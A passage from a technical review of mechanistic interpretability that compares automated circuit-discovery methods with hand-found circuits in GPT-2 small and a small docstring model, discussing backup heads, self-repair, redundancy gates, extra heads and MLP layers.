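Their main text describes one head, apparently 9.7, as copying the subject of the clause. The two descriptions agree if "negatively" refers to the logit difference, since copying "John" would lower it. So only half of the backup heads resemble the heads they are supposed to replace, and two seem to favour the wrong name. Wang and colleagues did not study this variety in depth. They note that these heads are individually the least important in the circuit, and that changing which backup heads are included does not affect its behaviour much. An algorithm that omits a particular backup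 head has therefore not clearly made an error.

Including the whole group makes the circuit more complete, but only by the easier tests. The reduced 13-head circuit failed the tests with random sets and whole classes of heads, which the full circuit passed. Both circuits did similarly badly in the search for the largest gap.

### Why removing one component at a time misses redundancy

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small artificial model. It is a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, which output x and y, and an MLP that computes

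output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the single prompt they used, both heads output 1. The MLP acts as an OR gate, since its output is 1 if at least one head is active:

| x | y | 1 − x − y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. The gradient for each head is zero even though removing both changes the output, because at x = y = 1 the value inside the ReLU is −1, and a small change to either head has no effect on the output.

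A correct circuit would contain both heads, but none of the three algorithms that Conmy and colleagues tested found both. ACDC recovered one. It removed the first head it tested because the output stayed at 1 without it, then kept the second because removing that too would have changed the output. The gradient-based HISP recovered neither head. Subnetwork Probing recovered one, along with several unnecessary nodes, some of which Conmy and colleagues could not explain.

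If heads 0.0 and 0.1 do exactly the same thing, ACDC's search order determines which one it keeps. By default, ACDC tests higher-numbered heads first, so it would remove head 0.1 and keep head 0.0. In the opposite order, it would keep head 0.1 instead. A researcher who saw only one of these circuits could wrongly conclude that the surviving head mattered more.

HISP fails because it takes the gradient at a single point. If x and y fall from 1 to 0 together, the gradient for each is 0 during the first half of the change and 1 during the second half. Averaging the gradient over the whole change, as EAP-IG does with intermediate inputs, would give each head a score of 0.5 and recover both.

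### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the OR example into a general account of what circuit searches miss. They describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each with one receiving component and usually several inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

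Most algorithms start from a run on the original prompt and corrupt parts of it, which researchers call noising. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores parts of the original run. The table shows how each gate responds when two inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Gate | Output | Corrupting one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
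| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | x + y | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting inputs reveals all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, and restoring them reveals all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates. The result for the remaining gate, which is OR when corrupting and AND when restoring, depends on the algorithm. ACDC and learned masks find one of its inputs, and which one a learned mask keeps depends on the mask's initial values. EAP finds none because it scores each edge with all the others still in place.

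Chen and colleagues proposed a version of ACDC that adds the increase in KL divergence from corrupting an edge to the increase from restoring it, and compares the total with the threshold. To sort the edges by gate, they compare the circuit found by corrupting edges with the one found by restoring them. They label an edge AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do. If one circuit is much larger than the other, many ADDER edges appear in only one of them and get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits at about the same number of edges.

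They tested the method on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they measured completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking how badly the model then did the task, since a missed redundant path would let the model keep doing it. On the IOI task, removing circuits found by the combined method did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by corruption alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP had failed to find any OR inputs.

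They also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. The next table shows how much the combined method reduced the average count on the IOI task.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The combined method gave more consistent circuits in every case, which supports the idea that arbitrary choices between OR inputs cause some of the variation between runs. But these figures don't show how much variation remained after the reduction. For ACDC, the reduction at 5,000 edges is about 2.5% of the circuit's size.

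Chen and colleagues matched the components of ACDC's gates to the classes in the manual IOI circuit. Nearly all the OR gates had inputs from a single class, as when several Induction Heads feed the same S-Inhibition Head. AND gates usually combined different classes, such as the S-Inhibition and Induction Heads that feed a Name Mover Head. An automated circuit that lacks one of several Induction Heads may therefore have the right mechanism but an incomplete list of the heads that carry it out.

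The combined method barely improved faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Their account predicts so small an improvement, because an OR gate needs only one input to keep working.

### Partial compensation and its causes

An OR gate compensates perfectly for a lost input, but language models rarely do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation, also called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model. They became interested in it while working on automated ablation with an algorithm similar to ACDC. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the most likely token changed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes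 restored about 70% of the token's lost score.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small. Further training on a task may also strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which self-repair after ablating head 9.9 increased with fine-tuning on IOI prompts.

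McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. In other cases, later MLP layers had been lowering the token's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. A simplified model shows why an ablation alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose that a component normally outputs x = u, a later component adds f, and the result is y = x + f:

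- With erasure, f = −x. The result is always 0, with or without the first component.
- With a backup, f = 0 while x = u, and f = u when x is missing. The result is always u.

Removing the first component leaves y unchanged in both cases, but only in the second does another component take over its work.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

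self-repair = Δ logit − Δ direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Across a range of models, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the rest of the model compensated for more than the head had contributed.

Part of this compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than from any head or MLP. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a helpful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They also found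 individual MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do so less when the head is ablated.

On the IOI task, too, backup heads explain only part of the self-repair. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the Name Mover Heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair, because they suppress a name less when earlier heads no longer predict it. Backup heads instead attend to the name more after the ablation and raise its score, because the Name Mover Heads' output normally reduces their attention to it.

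The Backup Name Mover Heads act as backups only on IOI prompts. Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names on more general text without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backup heads began moving names on IOI prompts too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, which the earlier heads usually act on first. The manual account was incomplete because it described the backup heads as a reserve, when they seem to be a second set of name-moving heads.

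### Backup heads and edge-based search

Backup heads also differ from OR inputs in when they act, which directly affects ACDC. Both inputs of an OR gate are always active, and the receiver's output is the same as it would be with only one. A backup head changes its output only when the Name Mover Heads' output is missing from its input.

ACDC cuts edges, so it can remove a Name Mover Head's contribution to the output without causing backup heads to compensate. When it cuts the edge from head 9.9 to the output, head 10.10 still receives 9.9's normal output through a separate edge, so its own output does not change. Apart from the effect of LayerNorm, the cut measures 9.9's full direct contribution, and ACDC keeps the edge. The edge from 10.10 to the output carries only that head's small normal contribution, so ACDC keeps it only if the threshold is low. The search order should make little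 difference here, because neither cut changes the other head's output.

Two results fit this reasoning. By Conmy and colleagues' list of head classes, ACDC's nine-head circuit contains all three Name Mover Heads and no backup heads. Chen and colleagues found that the edges from the three Name Mover Heads to the output form an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues' circuits do include some backup heads, and another method, contextual decomposition, also recovers some, so at least some backup heads are at least partly active in a normal run. But restoring parts of a corrupted run is not a general way to find backup heads, because it restores only what a head outputs in a normal run, which may be very little.

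### Searching again after the ablation

Gong and colleagues instead automated the step that had led Wang and colleagues to the backup heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of main components that the researcher supplies. For every other component u, it measures how much ablating u changes the output when S is present and when S is absent:

score(u) = effect of u without S − effect of u with S

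The effect is the average size of the change in the output distribution, regardless of which token becomes more likely. A backup head should score highly because its effect grows when S is removed. A head whose effect is the same with or without S scores zero.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three Name Mover Heads as S and the other 141 heads as candidates. The table shows how well different scores separated the eight backup heads from the other candidates, again measured by area under the curve.

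| Score | State of the model | Area |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| AtP* (a refined gradient score) | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient after the ablation | Name Mover Heads removed | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

EAP-IG averages the gradient, which would solve Conmy and colleagues' example, so its low result is further evidence that backup heads are not simple OR inputs. Gong and colleagues also proved that scores from the intact model can fail completely, by constructing a case in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone. No score based on these quantities can distinguish the two, although only the backup matters once the main components are removed. The proof concerns a completely inactive backup, whereas AtP*'s area above 0.5 suggests that the IOI backup heads are weakly detectable in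 the intact model.

Conditional co-ablation scores high partly because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their effect after the same ablation. A score close to their criterion did even better, at 0.971. Other tests provide more independent support. When Gong and colleagues replaced S with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40, so general disruption of the model does not explain the result. They also ablated the Name Mover Heads while holding the selected heads at their normal outputs. This sharply reduced the logit difference, which shows that changes in the selected heads' outputs account for much of the compensation. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained.

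*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more broadly for a backup circuit by removing every edge of a circuit found by EAP-IG and searching again in what was left. In all four models, the new circuits had faithfulness close to zero. This is evidence against a separate second circuit, but the test could miss backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. In Chen and colleagues' IOI circuit, backup heads receive input from S-Inhibition Heads, which also feed the Name Mover Heads. Removing the whole circuit would therefore also disable the backup heads.

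### Whether backup heads switch on

Most descriptions of backup heads suggest that they are off until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they respond continuously, and that an ablation reveals a relationship already present in the intact model. Instead of only removing a signal, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

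contribution = a + γλ

The constant a does not depend on the signal, and γ is negative for components that counteract the signal. In a hypothetical example with a = 0.2 and γ = −0.2, the contribution is 0 at normal signal strength, 0.1 at half strength and 0.2 with no signal. A component that switched on at a threshold would instead stay at 0 until the signal became weak enough.

Most of their evidence comes from four larger models that judged whether statements were true. In these models, 68 of 81 downstream neurons and weight directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven had negative slopes.

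This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' proof. In the example, ablating the component in the intact model would have no effect because its two terms cancel, but the component would respond to any weakening of the signal. A backup head can therefore contribute nothing to the answer on normal prompts even though it is always connected to the Name Mover Heads. However, three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the straight line, and in the larger models the response levelled off once the reversed signal became stronger than normal.

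### When an omission is an error

A circuit meant to explain how GPT-2 small answers normal IOI prompts should leave out an idle backup head, because the head adds almost nothing to the answer. The 13-head circuit closely matches the model's logit difference without any backup heads. Including head 11.2, which mainly supports "John", would make the explanation harder to defend.

Omitting redundant components becomes an error when researchers claim the circuit is complete or use it to predict the effects of interventions. For example, GPT-2 small keeps about 95% of its logit difference without its Name Mover Heads, but someone relying on the 13-head circuit would expect it to fail. Researchers could also believe they had removed a behaviour from a model when other heads could still produce it.

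Redundant inputs that are active in normal runs need different treatment. If ACDC keeps only one of two equivalent Induction Heads, its circuit leaves out a head the model is using, and which head it keeps may depend only on the search order. The omission is an artifact of the method, even if the circuit is faithful.

It is uncertain how often this affects real circuits. Rushing and Nanda expect most important components to remain visible, because compensation is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. They see a greater risk for borderline components, which uneven compensation could push to either side of a threshold. Backup heads are a larger problem when researchers use the manual IOI circuit to grade algorithms. An algorithm that found every head except the backups would recover only 18 of 26. It would be fairer to score the eight backup heads separately, and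 only for methods that also test the model after an ablation.

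## Attention heads that automated search adds

Automated search can also return attention heads that are not in the manual circuit. An extra head may have a real function that the researchers missed, or it may appear only because the threshold was loose. The clearest head-by-head comparison comes from a model that is much smaller than GPT-2 small and has only eight heads in its manual circuit.

### Completing Python documentation

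Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The task is to predict the next argument name in a docstring, the text that documents a function. In one prompt, the function takes the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option. The docstring describes "state" on one line and "size" on the next, and a third line breaks off after ":param". The correct continuation is "shape", which follows "size" in the function's definition. The model chose the correct argument on 56% of prompts, compared with 17% for random guessing.

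In the manual account, the model finds the answer in three steps:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies that information on to "shape".
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the last ":param".
3. From there, heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match to attend to "shape" in the definition, and copy it as the answer.

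Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same task with KL divergence and a threshold of τ = 0.095. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the argument names in both the definition and the docstring with random ones. The two methods agreed on five heads:

| Found by | Head | Role in the manual account |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | Transforms the embedding of the current token |
| Both | 1.4 | Copies information in both the definition and the docstring |
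| Both | 2.0 | Copies information from the comma to the next argument |
| Both | 3.0, 3.6 | Copy the answer |
| ACDC only | 1.0 | Uncertain, perhaps similar to 1.4 |
| Manual search only | 0.2 | Helps 1.4 find the argument that follows ":param" |
| Manual search only | 0.4 | Supplies the position information that 1.4 uses to favour the latest line |
| Manual search only | 1.2 | Reduces the attention of 3.0 and 3.6 to names in the docstring |

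### How well the circuits perform

Conmy and colleagues compared several versions of the circuit. The logit difference here is the correct argument's score minus the highest score among the wrong ones, so a negative value means that a wrong argument usually scores higher.

| Circuit | KL divergence | Logit difference | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 0.48 | 1,377 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 258 |
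| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 98 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 1.2 | −1.7 | 34 |
| Manual, eight heads with all connections | 0.83 | −0.62 | 464 |
| Manual, selected connections only | 1.1 | −1.6 | 37 |

The 37-edge circuit is a reconstruction. Heimersheim and Janiak lacked the software to test individual connections, so Conmy and colleagues built it from their description of the important ones. (They give its size as 39 edges in one passage and 37 elsewhere.)

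The 34-edge ACDC circuit used in the head-by-head comparison looks much like this reconstruction, and the two score almost the same. But both have a strongly negative logit difference, so neither does the task well. The agreement on five heads suggests that both methods found the core of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that this core is enough to do the task.

The 98-edge circuit beats the eight-head manual circuit on both measures with 79% fewer edges. The manual circuit may do worse because it lacks useful heads, or because it includes harmful connections, as it keeps every connection between its eight heads. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but Heimersheim and Janiak's own tests support the first.

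### Head 1.0

With every head ablated except the eight in the manual circuit, the model chose the correct argument on 42% of prompts. When Heimersheim and Janiak added head 1.0, the success rate rose to 48%. Adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 as well raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's rate. Further additions brought only small gains.

The manual study had already listed head 1.0 as a lead, so ACDC did not discover it. Conmy and colleagues claim only that ACDC showed for the first time where the head belongs in the circuit. This is useful because the manual test had shown that 1.0 helps but not which connections it uses.

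It is less clear that head 1.0 matters in the full model. Heimersheim and Janiak thought it might copy information from recent tokens, as 1.4 does, but it seemed relevant only when they restricted the model to the heads in their circuit. That may also be why ACDC kept it, since a head that does little in the full model could become important once the search has cut many other connections.

Head 1.0 reveals a gap in the hand-found circuit as Heimersheim and Janiak tested it, because the circuit's eight heads work better with it. To show a gap in their account of the intact model, someone would have to ablate 1.0 while leaving all the other heads in place and find a clear drop in performance.

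### Head 1.2 and the threshold

Head 1.2 is the reverse case, a weak head that Heimersheim and Janiak included and ACDC left out. The heads that copy the answer, 3.0 and 3.6, should attend to the definition, but they also attend slightly to "size" in the docstring, which makes the model more likely to give "size" as a wrong answer. The researchers found evidence that head 1.2 reduces this stray attention.

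The head's effect is small. Replacing its output at one of the documented names changed the logit difference by only −0.12, and doing so at the correct argument in the definition changed it by −0.20. ACDC's larger circuits, including the one with 98 edges, contain the head, so its absence from the smallest circuit is more a result of the threshold than evidence about the manual account.

### Heads 0.2 and 0.4 and the corrupted prompts

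Conmy and colleagues judged heads 0.2 and 0.4 irrelevant on these prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak called both heads essential but said their patching experiments could not reveal them.

If a head's output is the same on the normal and corrupted prompts, cutting its edges changes nothing, so ACDC removes them at any positive threshold, however much the model depends on that output.

Both heads seem close to this situation. To find "size" in the docstring, head 1.4 needs a signal that this word follows ":param", and head 0.2 appears to provide it. The corrupted prompts have different argument names but the same ":param", so this part of 0.2's output hardly changes. Heimersheim and Janiak found the head only when they replaced ":param" itself. They inferred its role from this quick experiment and its attention pattern, and were less confident about that role than about the rest of the circuit.

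The evidence for 0.4 is more direct. Head 1.4 attends more to the latest documented argument, "size", than to the earlier "state". When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the two words' positional embeddings, which encode where each word stands, this preference barely changed. When they swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two positions, the preference reversed. Head 0.4 spreads its attention over all the tokens so far, so the share each token gets shrinks later in the text, which indicates position. The corrupted prompts also keep the lines in the same order.

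ACDC was therefore right to omit heads 0.2 and 0.4 only in the narrow sense that they carry little information about the argument names. If the circuit should include everything the model needs to complete the docstring, the omission is an artifact of the method, and the evidence for this is stronger for 0.4 than for 0.2.

With KL divergence, ACDC's area under the curve on the docstring task was 0.982, higher than on the IOI task. But Conmy and colleagues had removed heads 0.2 and 0.4 from the reference circuit, so omitting them did not lower ACDC's score.

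### Heads 9.2 and 11.11 in the IOI task

Heads 9.2 and 11.11 are extra heads that ACDC found in its IOI run at the low threshold of 0.00398. Conmy and colleagues don't say what either head does, and the heads' roles in the task remain unclear.

Automated search can recover part of a manual circuit in GPT-2 small without adding heads. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, one ACDC run kept 68 edges, all of them in the manual circuit. However, it avoided extra components partly by keeping so few edges, and it missed most of the manual circuit's 262.

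Head 11.11 is in the last layer, so it can affect the answer only directly or through the final MLP. If it strongly favoured "Mary" over "John" directly, or the reverse, Wang and colleagues should have found it in the first step of their backward search. Head 9.2 can affect the answer in more ways, because heads and MLPs in the last two layers can use its output.

Either head could still change the model's predictions without changing the logit difference, which compares only the two names. In an invented example, "Mary" and "John" together have a probability of 50%, and removing a head lowers both of their logits by 0.2. The logit difference stays the same. But the names' combined probability falls to about 45%, and the KL divergence is

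D = 0.5 × 0.2 + log(0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.005

A head might help the model predict that a name comes next, but not which name. ACDC would keep such a head at a threshold of 0.00398 and drop it at 0.0575. A manual study that measures the logit difference would have no reason to include it. Heimersheim and Janiak deliberately set a similar limit when they studied how the model selects among argument names, not how it predicts that an argument name should follow.

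There is no direct evidence that 9.2 or 11.11 works this way. The features most strongly associated with 9.2 in ordinary text concern complex concepts such as discrimination and safety, which have no obvious connection to the IOI task. But a head can have several functions, and these features describe only the most prominent part of what it does.

### Extra heads in later IOI circuits

Head 3.2 is a better candidate for a function that the manual study missed, because two later analyses identified it by different methods. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced how the model performs the task using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few simpler features. It matched these features to attention heads and reported that the results were strongly consistent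 with the manual circuit.

However, the analysis places 3.2 and 4.1 with the Previous Token Heads and 7.6 with the S-Inhibition Heads, and none of these three is among the 26 heads of the manual circuit. "4.1" may be a misprint for 4.11, which is in the manual circuit, but that would not explain 3.2 or 7.6.

The other analysis is by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt and needs no corrupted prompts:

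1. It starts from components that directly affect the score of the correct answer.
2. For each head it reaches, it takes the pair of tokens between which the head attends and splits the input at these tokens into contributions from earlier components.
3. It removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention between the two tokens falls below a threshold.
4. It adds the sources of these contributions to the circuit and repeats the process for the heads among them.

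Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit for prompts that name "Mary" first with one for prompts that name "John" first. The signals that direct the attention of head 4.7 in the "Mary" circuit closely matched those for head 3.2 in the "John" circuit. The researchers suggest that different heads can route similar information in different prompts. Neither head is in the manual circuit. If each mattered for only one word order, its average effect over a mixed set of prompts would be smaller, which could explain why a manual search missed it.

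This still does not prove that the hand-found circuit has a gap. ACC++ identifies what makes heads attend where they do, but matching signals do not show how much the answer depends on head 3.2. Measuring that would require ablating the head on prompts with each word order.

### Why small effects are common

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) observed that most heads in GPT-2 small write at least a little into the part of the residual stream that a given later head uses for its queries or keys. A search that kept every head with a non-zero effect on a later head would therefore keep most of the model.

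To separate signal from noise, they split the score that determines a head's attention between two tokens into 64 terms. They treated the largest group of terms with a sum of zero or less as noise. If the terms were 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four would add up to −0.5 and count as noise, leaving 6 and 4 as the signal. In practice, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, often only two or three. They then looked for earlier heads that contributed to the remaining terms.

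Approximations in the scoring can also add components that the task does not need. Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with its predecessor, ACC, which replaces the attention calculation with a simpler linear one. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 205 nodes and 639 edges with ACC, but 85 nodes and 154 edges with ACC++. A node here is a component at one token position, so a single head can account for several nodes. They conclude that many of the components ACC++ dropped were probably spurious.

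Their criterion for "spurious" is whether the later head would still attend to the same token. A component that meets it could still affect what the head copies from that token, so the label applies only to attention. The comparison still shows that a large share of a circuit can depend on how the method approximates the model.

Conmy and colleagues looked for false discoveries more directly by running their algorithms on a small model before and after shuffling its weights, which should leave no meaningful circuit. All the methods matched the trained model's output much better than the shuffled model's. But in some set-ups, HISP and Subnetwork Probing made some progress in matching the shuffled model's output, which suggests they are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

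### Heads that serve many tasks

An extra head can also affect the output without doing anything specific to the task. Head 0.5 in the docstring model is an example of this kind of effect, although both methods found it. Patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the full model's average of 0.48. But when Heimersheim and Janiak forced the head to attend only to the current token throughout the prompt, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. Most of its contribution is therefore a fixed transformation of each token's embedding. They expected the head to show up wherever later heads read information about tokens, which would include many other tasks.

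Other heads serve a group of related tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a larger GPT-2 model to compare the IOI task with questions about the colours of objects. A typical colour prompt lists an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and ends with a question about the textbook's colour. Both tasks require the model to find a matching word earlier in the text and copy something from the context. Of the most important heads for each task, selected with a 2% cutoff, 25 of 32 (78%) were shared.

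The overlap may be much smaller for less similar tasks. Merullo and colleagues note that the published GPT-2 small circuits for the IOI task and for predicting a later year share essentially no heads or specific behaviours. But Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, report that Induction Heads support both tasks in the Pythia models they studied. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular head serves many tasks, because they cannot infer it from the head's type or from results in another model.

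### Four reasons for an extra head

These cases suggest four reasons why an algorithm might include a head that the manual account lacks. Heads 1.2 and 0.5 are examples of weak and general contributions, although neither is an extra head in the docstring comparison.

| Reason | What would distinguish it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers missed a real function | Ablating the head in the intact model clearly changes the answer on new prompts, and what it reads and writes fits a step of the task | 3.2 in GPT-2 small, if ablation confirms it |
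| The head plays a weak supporting role | The effect is small but has the same direction in new samples of prompts | 1.2 in the docstring model |
| The head provides a general service | Ablating it also harms unrelated tasks, or a fixed operation can replace it with little loss | 0.5 in the docstring model |
| A loose threshold let the head in by chance | The effect disappears or changes sign on new prompts, or the head drops out when the search order changes | Some of the components that ACC++ removed |

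Head 1.0 doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it seems to matter mainly once other heads have been removed. Researchers should therefore measure an extra head's effect both in the intact model and in the circuit. If the effect appears only in the circuit, the head may be making up for something the circuit lacks.

A head can also have more than one of these properties. Like the Induction Heads, an extra head may perform a general function and also carry out a specific step of the task.

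The low threshold makes a major missed function the least likely of the four explanations for heads 9.2 and 11.11, particularly for 11.11. The other three remain open. Conmy and colleagues used only one sentence template, so a useful first test would be to ablate each head on new names and templates. If neither the logit difference nor the combined probability of the two names changed consistently, chance would be the best explanation. If only the combined probability changed, the head would be helping to predict that a name comes next, and a manual account of how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" could reasonably leave it out.

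## MLP layers that the manual account leaves out

Automated search also returns MLP layers. The manual IOI circuit lists none of the 12 in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads and left every MLP running. They never concluded that MLPs play no part in the task, and an MLP's absence from their circuit is hardly evidence that the model can do without it. A simple comparison still counts every MLP an algorithm finds as an extra component.

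### What an MLP layer does

An MLP layer updates each token position separately. Apart from normalisation and constant terms, it computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GeLU(W_in · x)

where x is the residual stream at that position. In GPT-2 small, the matrix W_in converts the stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 values, one for each neuron. The function GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. W_out then converts the result into an update of 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

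An MLP can therefore combine pieces of information that are already at a position, but it can't fetch anything from another position. In the IOI task the model has to get a name from the start of the sentence to the end, and only attention heads can do that. This is why Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads. They did ablate MLPs in a side experiment:

| MLP layers ablated | Effect on the logit difference |
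|---|---|
| The first layer (MLP 0) | Changes sign |
| Any single later layer | Little change |
| All 11 later layers | Falls from 3.56 to −1.1 |

A logit difference of −1.1 means that the model assigns "John" about three times the probability of "Mary". The model depends on the later MLPs as a group, although each seems dispensable on its own. Many small contributions may add up, or the layers may compensate for one another as some heads do. Ablating 11 layers at once could also disrupt processing that GPT-2 small needs for almost any text. Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

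### Unexamined MLPs and the reference circuit

When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit, they ablated the heads outside it and let all 12 MLPs run on the output of the remaining 26 heads. The 87% of the logit difference they recovered therefore came from the heads and MLPs together. The full model fails without its later MLPs, so the 26 heads would almost certainly fail without them too.

Connections in the manual circuit can also include MLPs that it does not show. Path patching held the other heads fixed but recomputed any MLP between the sender and the receiver. The manual account's "direct effect" of head 9.9 on the output therefore covers eight routes, one with no MLP and seven through one or more of MLPs 9, 10 and 11. ACDC treats each step of these routes as a separate edge. If it keeps the edges from 9.9 to MLP 10 and from MLP 10 to the output, it is spelling out part of a connection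 that the manual account already contains, even though MLP 10 looks like an extra component.

Conmy and colleagues' 1,041-edge reference circuit includes all the MLP connections, although no one had examined those layers. An algorithm therefore scores lower for dropping an MLP connection, even one that does nothing. A comparison that lists only heads has the opposite bias, because every MLP the algorithm keeps counts as a mistake.

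### The first MLP layer

Researchers usually describe MLP 0 as an extension of the token embedding. Its input contains only the embedding and the outputs of the 12 heads in layer 0, so its output should depend mostly on the token at that position. Later components would then use the embedding and MLP 0's output together as a richer representation of the token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, and MLP 0 may help separate those two uses.

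The Name Mover Heads' high copy scores offer some support, because Wang and colleagues calculated them from the residual stream just after MLP 0. The stream at that point evidently contains the name in a form that heads in layers 9 and 10 can use. But they did not run the same test on the raw embedding, so the result doesn't show that MLP 0 makes the name readable.

The sign change after ablating MLP 0 is harder to explain. If the ablation only made the names hard to tell apart, the logit difference should fall to about zero, since the model would favor neither name. Perhaps some heads can still copy names from the raw embedding, and "John" benefits from appearing twice. A more direct test would replace MLP 0's output at each position with its average output for that token in other texts. If GPT-2 small still solved the task, MLP 0 would be acting as a fixed lookup table. Heimersheim and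 Janiak ran a similar test on head 0.5 in the docstring model.

In either case, the manual account omits a layer the model depends on. The gap is small if the embedding explanation is right, because MLP 0 would then do the same thing for most tasks and nothing specific to IOI.

### Tasks with MLPs at the centre

MLPs are central to the manual account of Greater-Than, the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a later year. According to Conmy and colleagues, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced the comparison to late-layer MLPs, then looked for the earlier components that identify the starting year. ACDC recovered a similar path, from MLP 0 through middle-layer heads to late MLPs.

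That manual study examined MLPs, so its circuit could exclude some of them. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists results with and without this exclusion, measured as the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. The full model scores 0.817. The manual circuit's heads score 0.768 with every MLP running, and the circuit scores 0.727 with most MLPs ablated. For this task, "not in the circuit" means that researchers removed a layer and found that the model could still mostly do the task.

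The third case began with ACDC. Mathwin and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Their corrupted prompts replaced the name with "That person". They also gave the most relevant token positions their own nodes in the graph, so the search could distinguish what an MLP does at the name from what it does later in the sentence. Conmy and colleagues describe the resulting circuit as follows:

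1. At the name, head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the embedding. Other MLPs, especially 3 and 5, process it further.
2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name and carry the information to the word "is".
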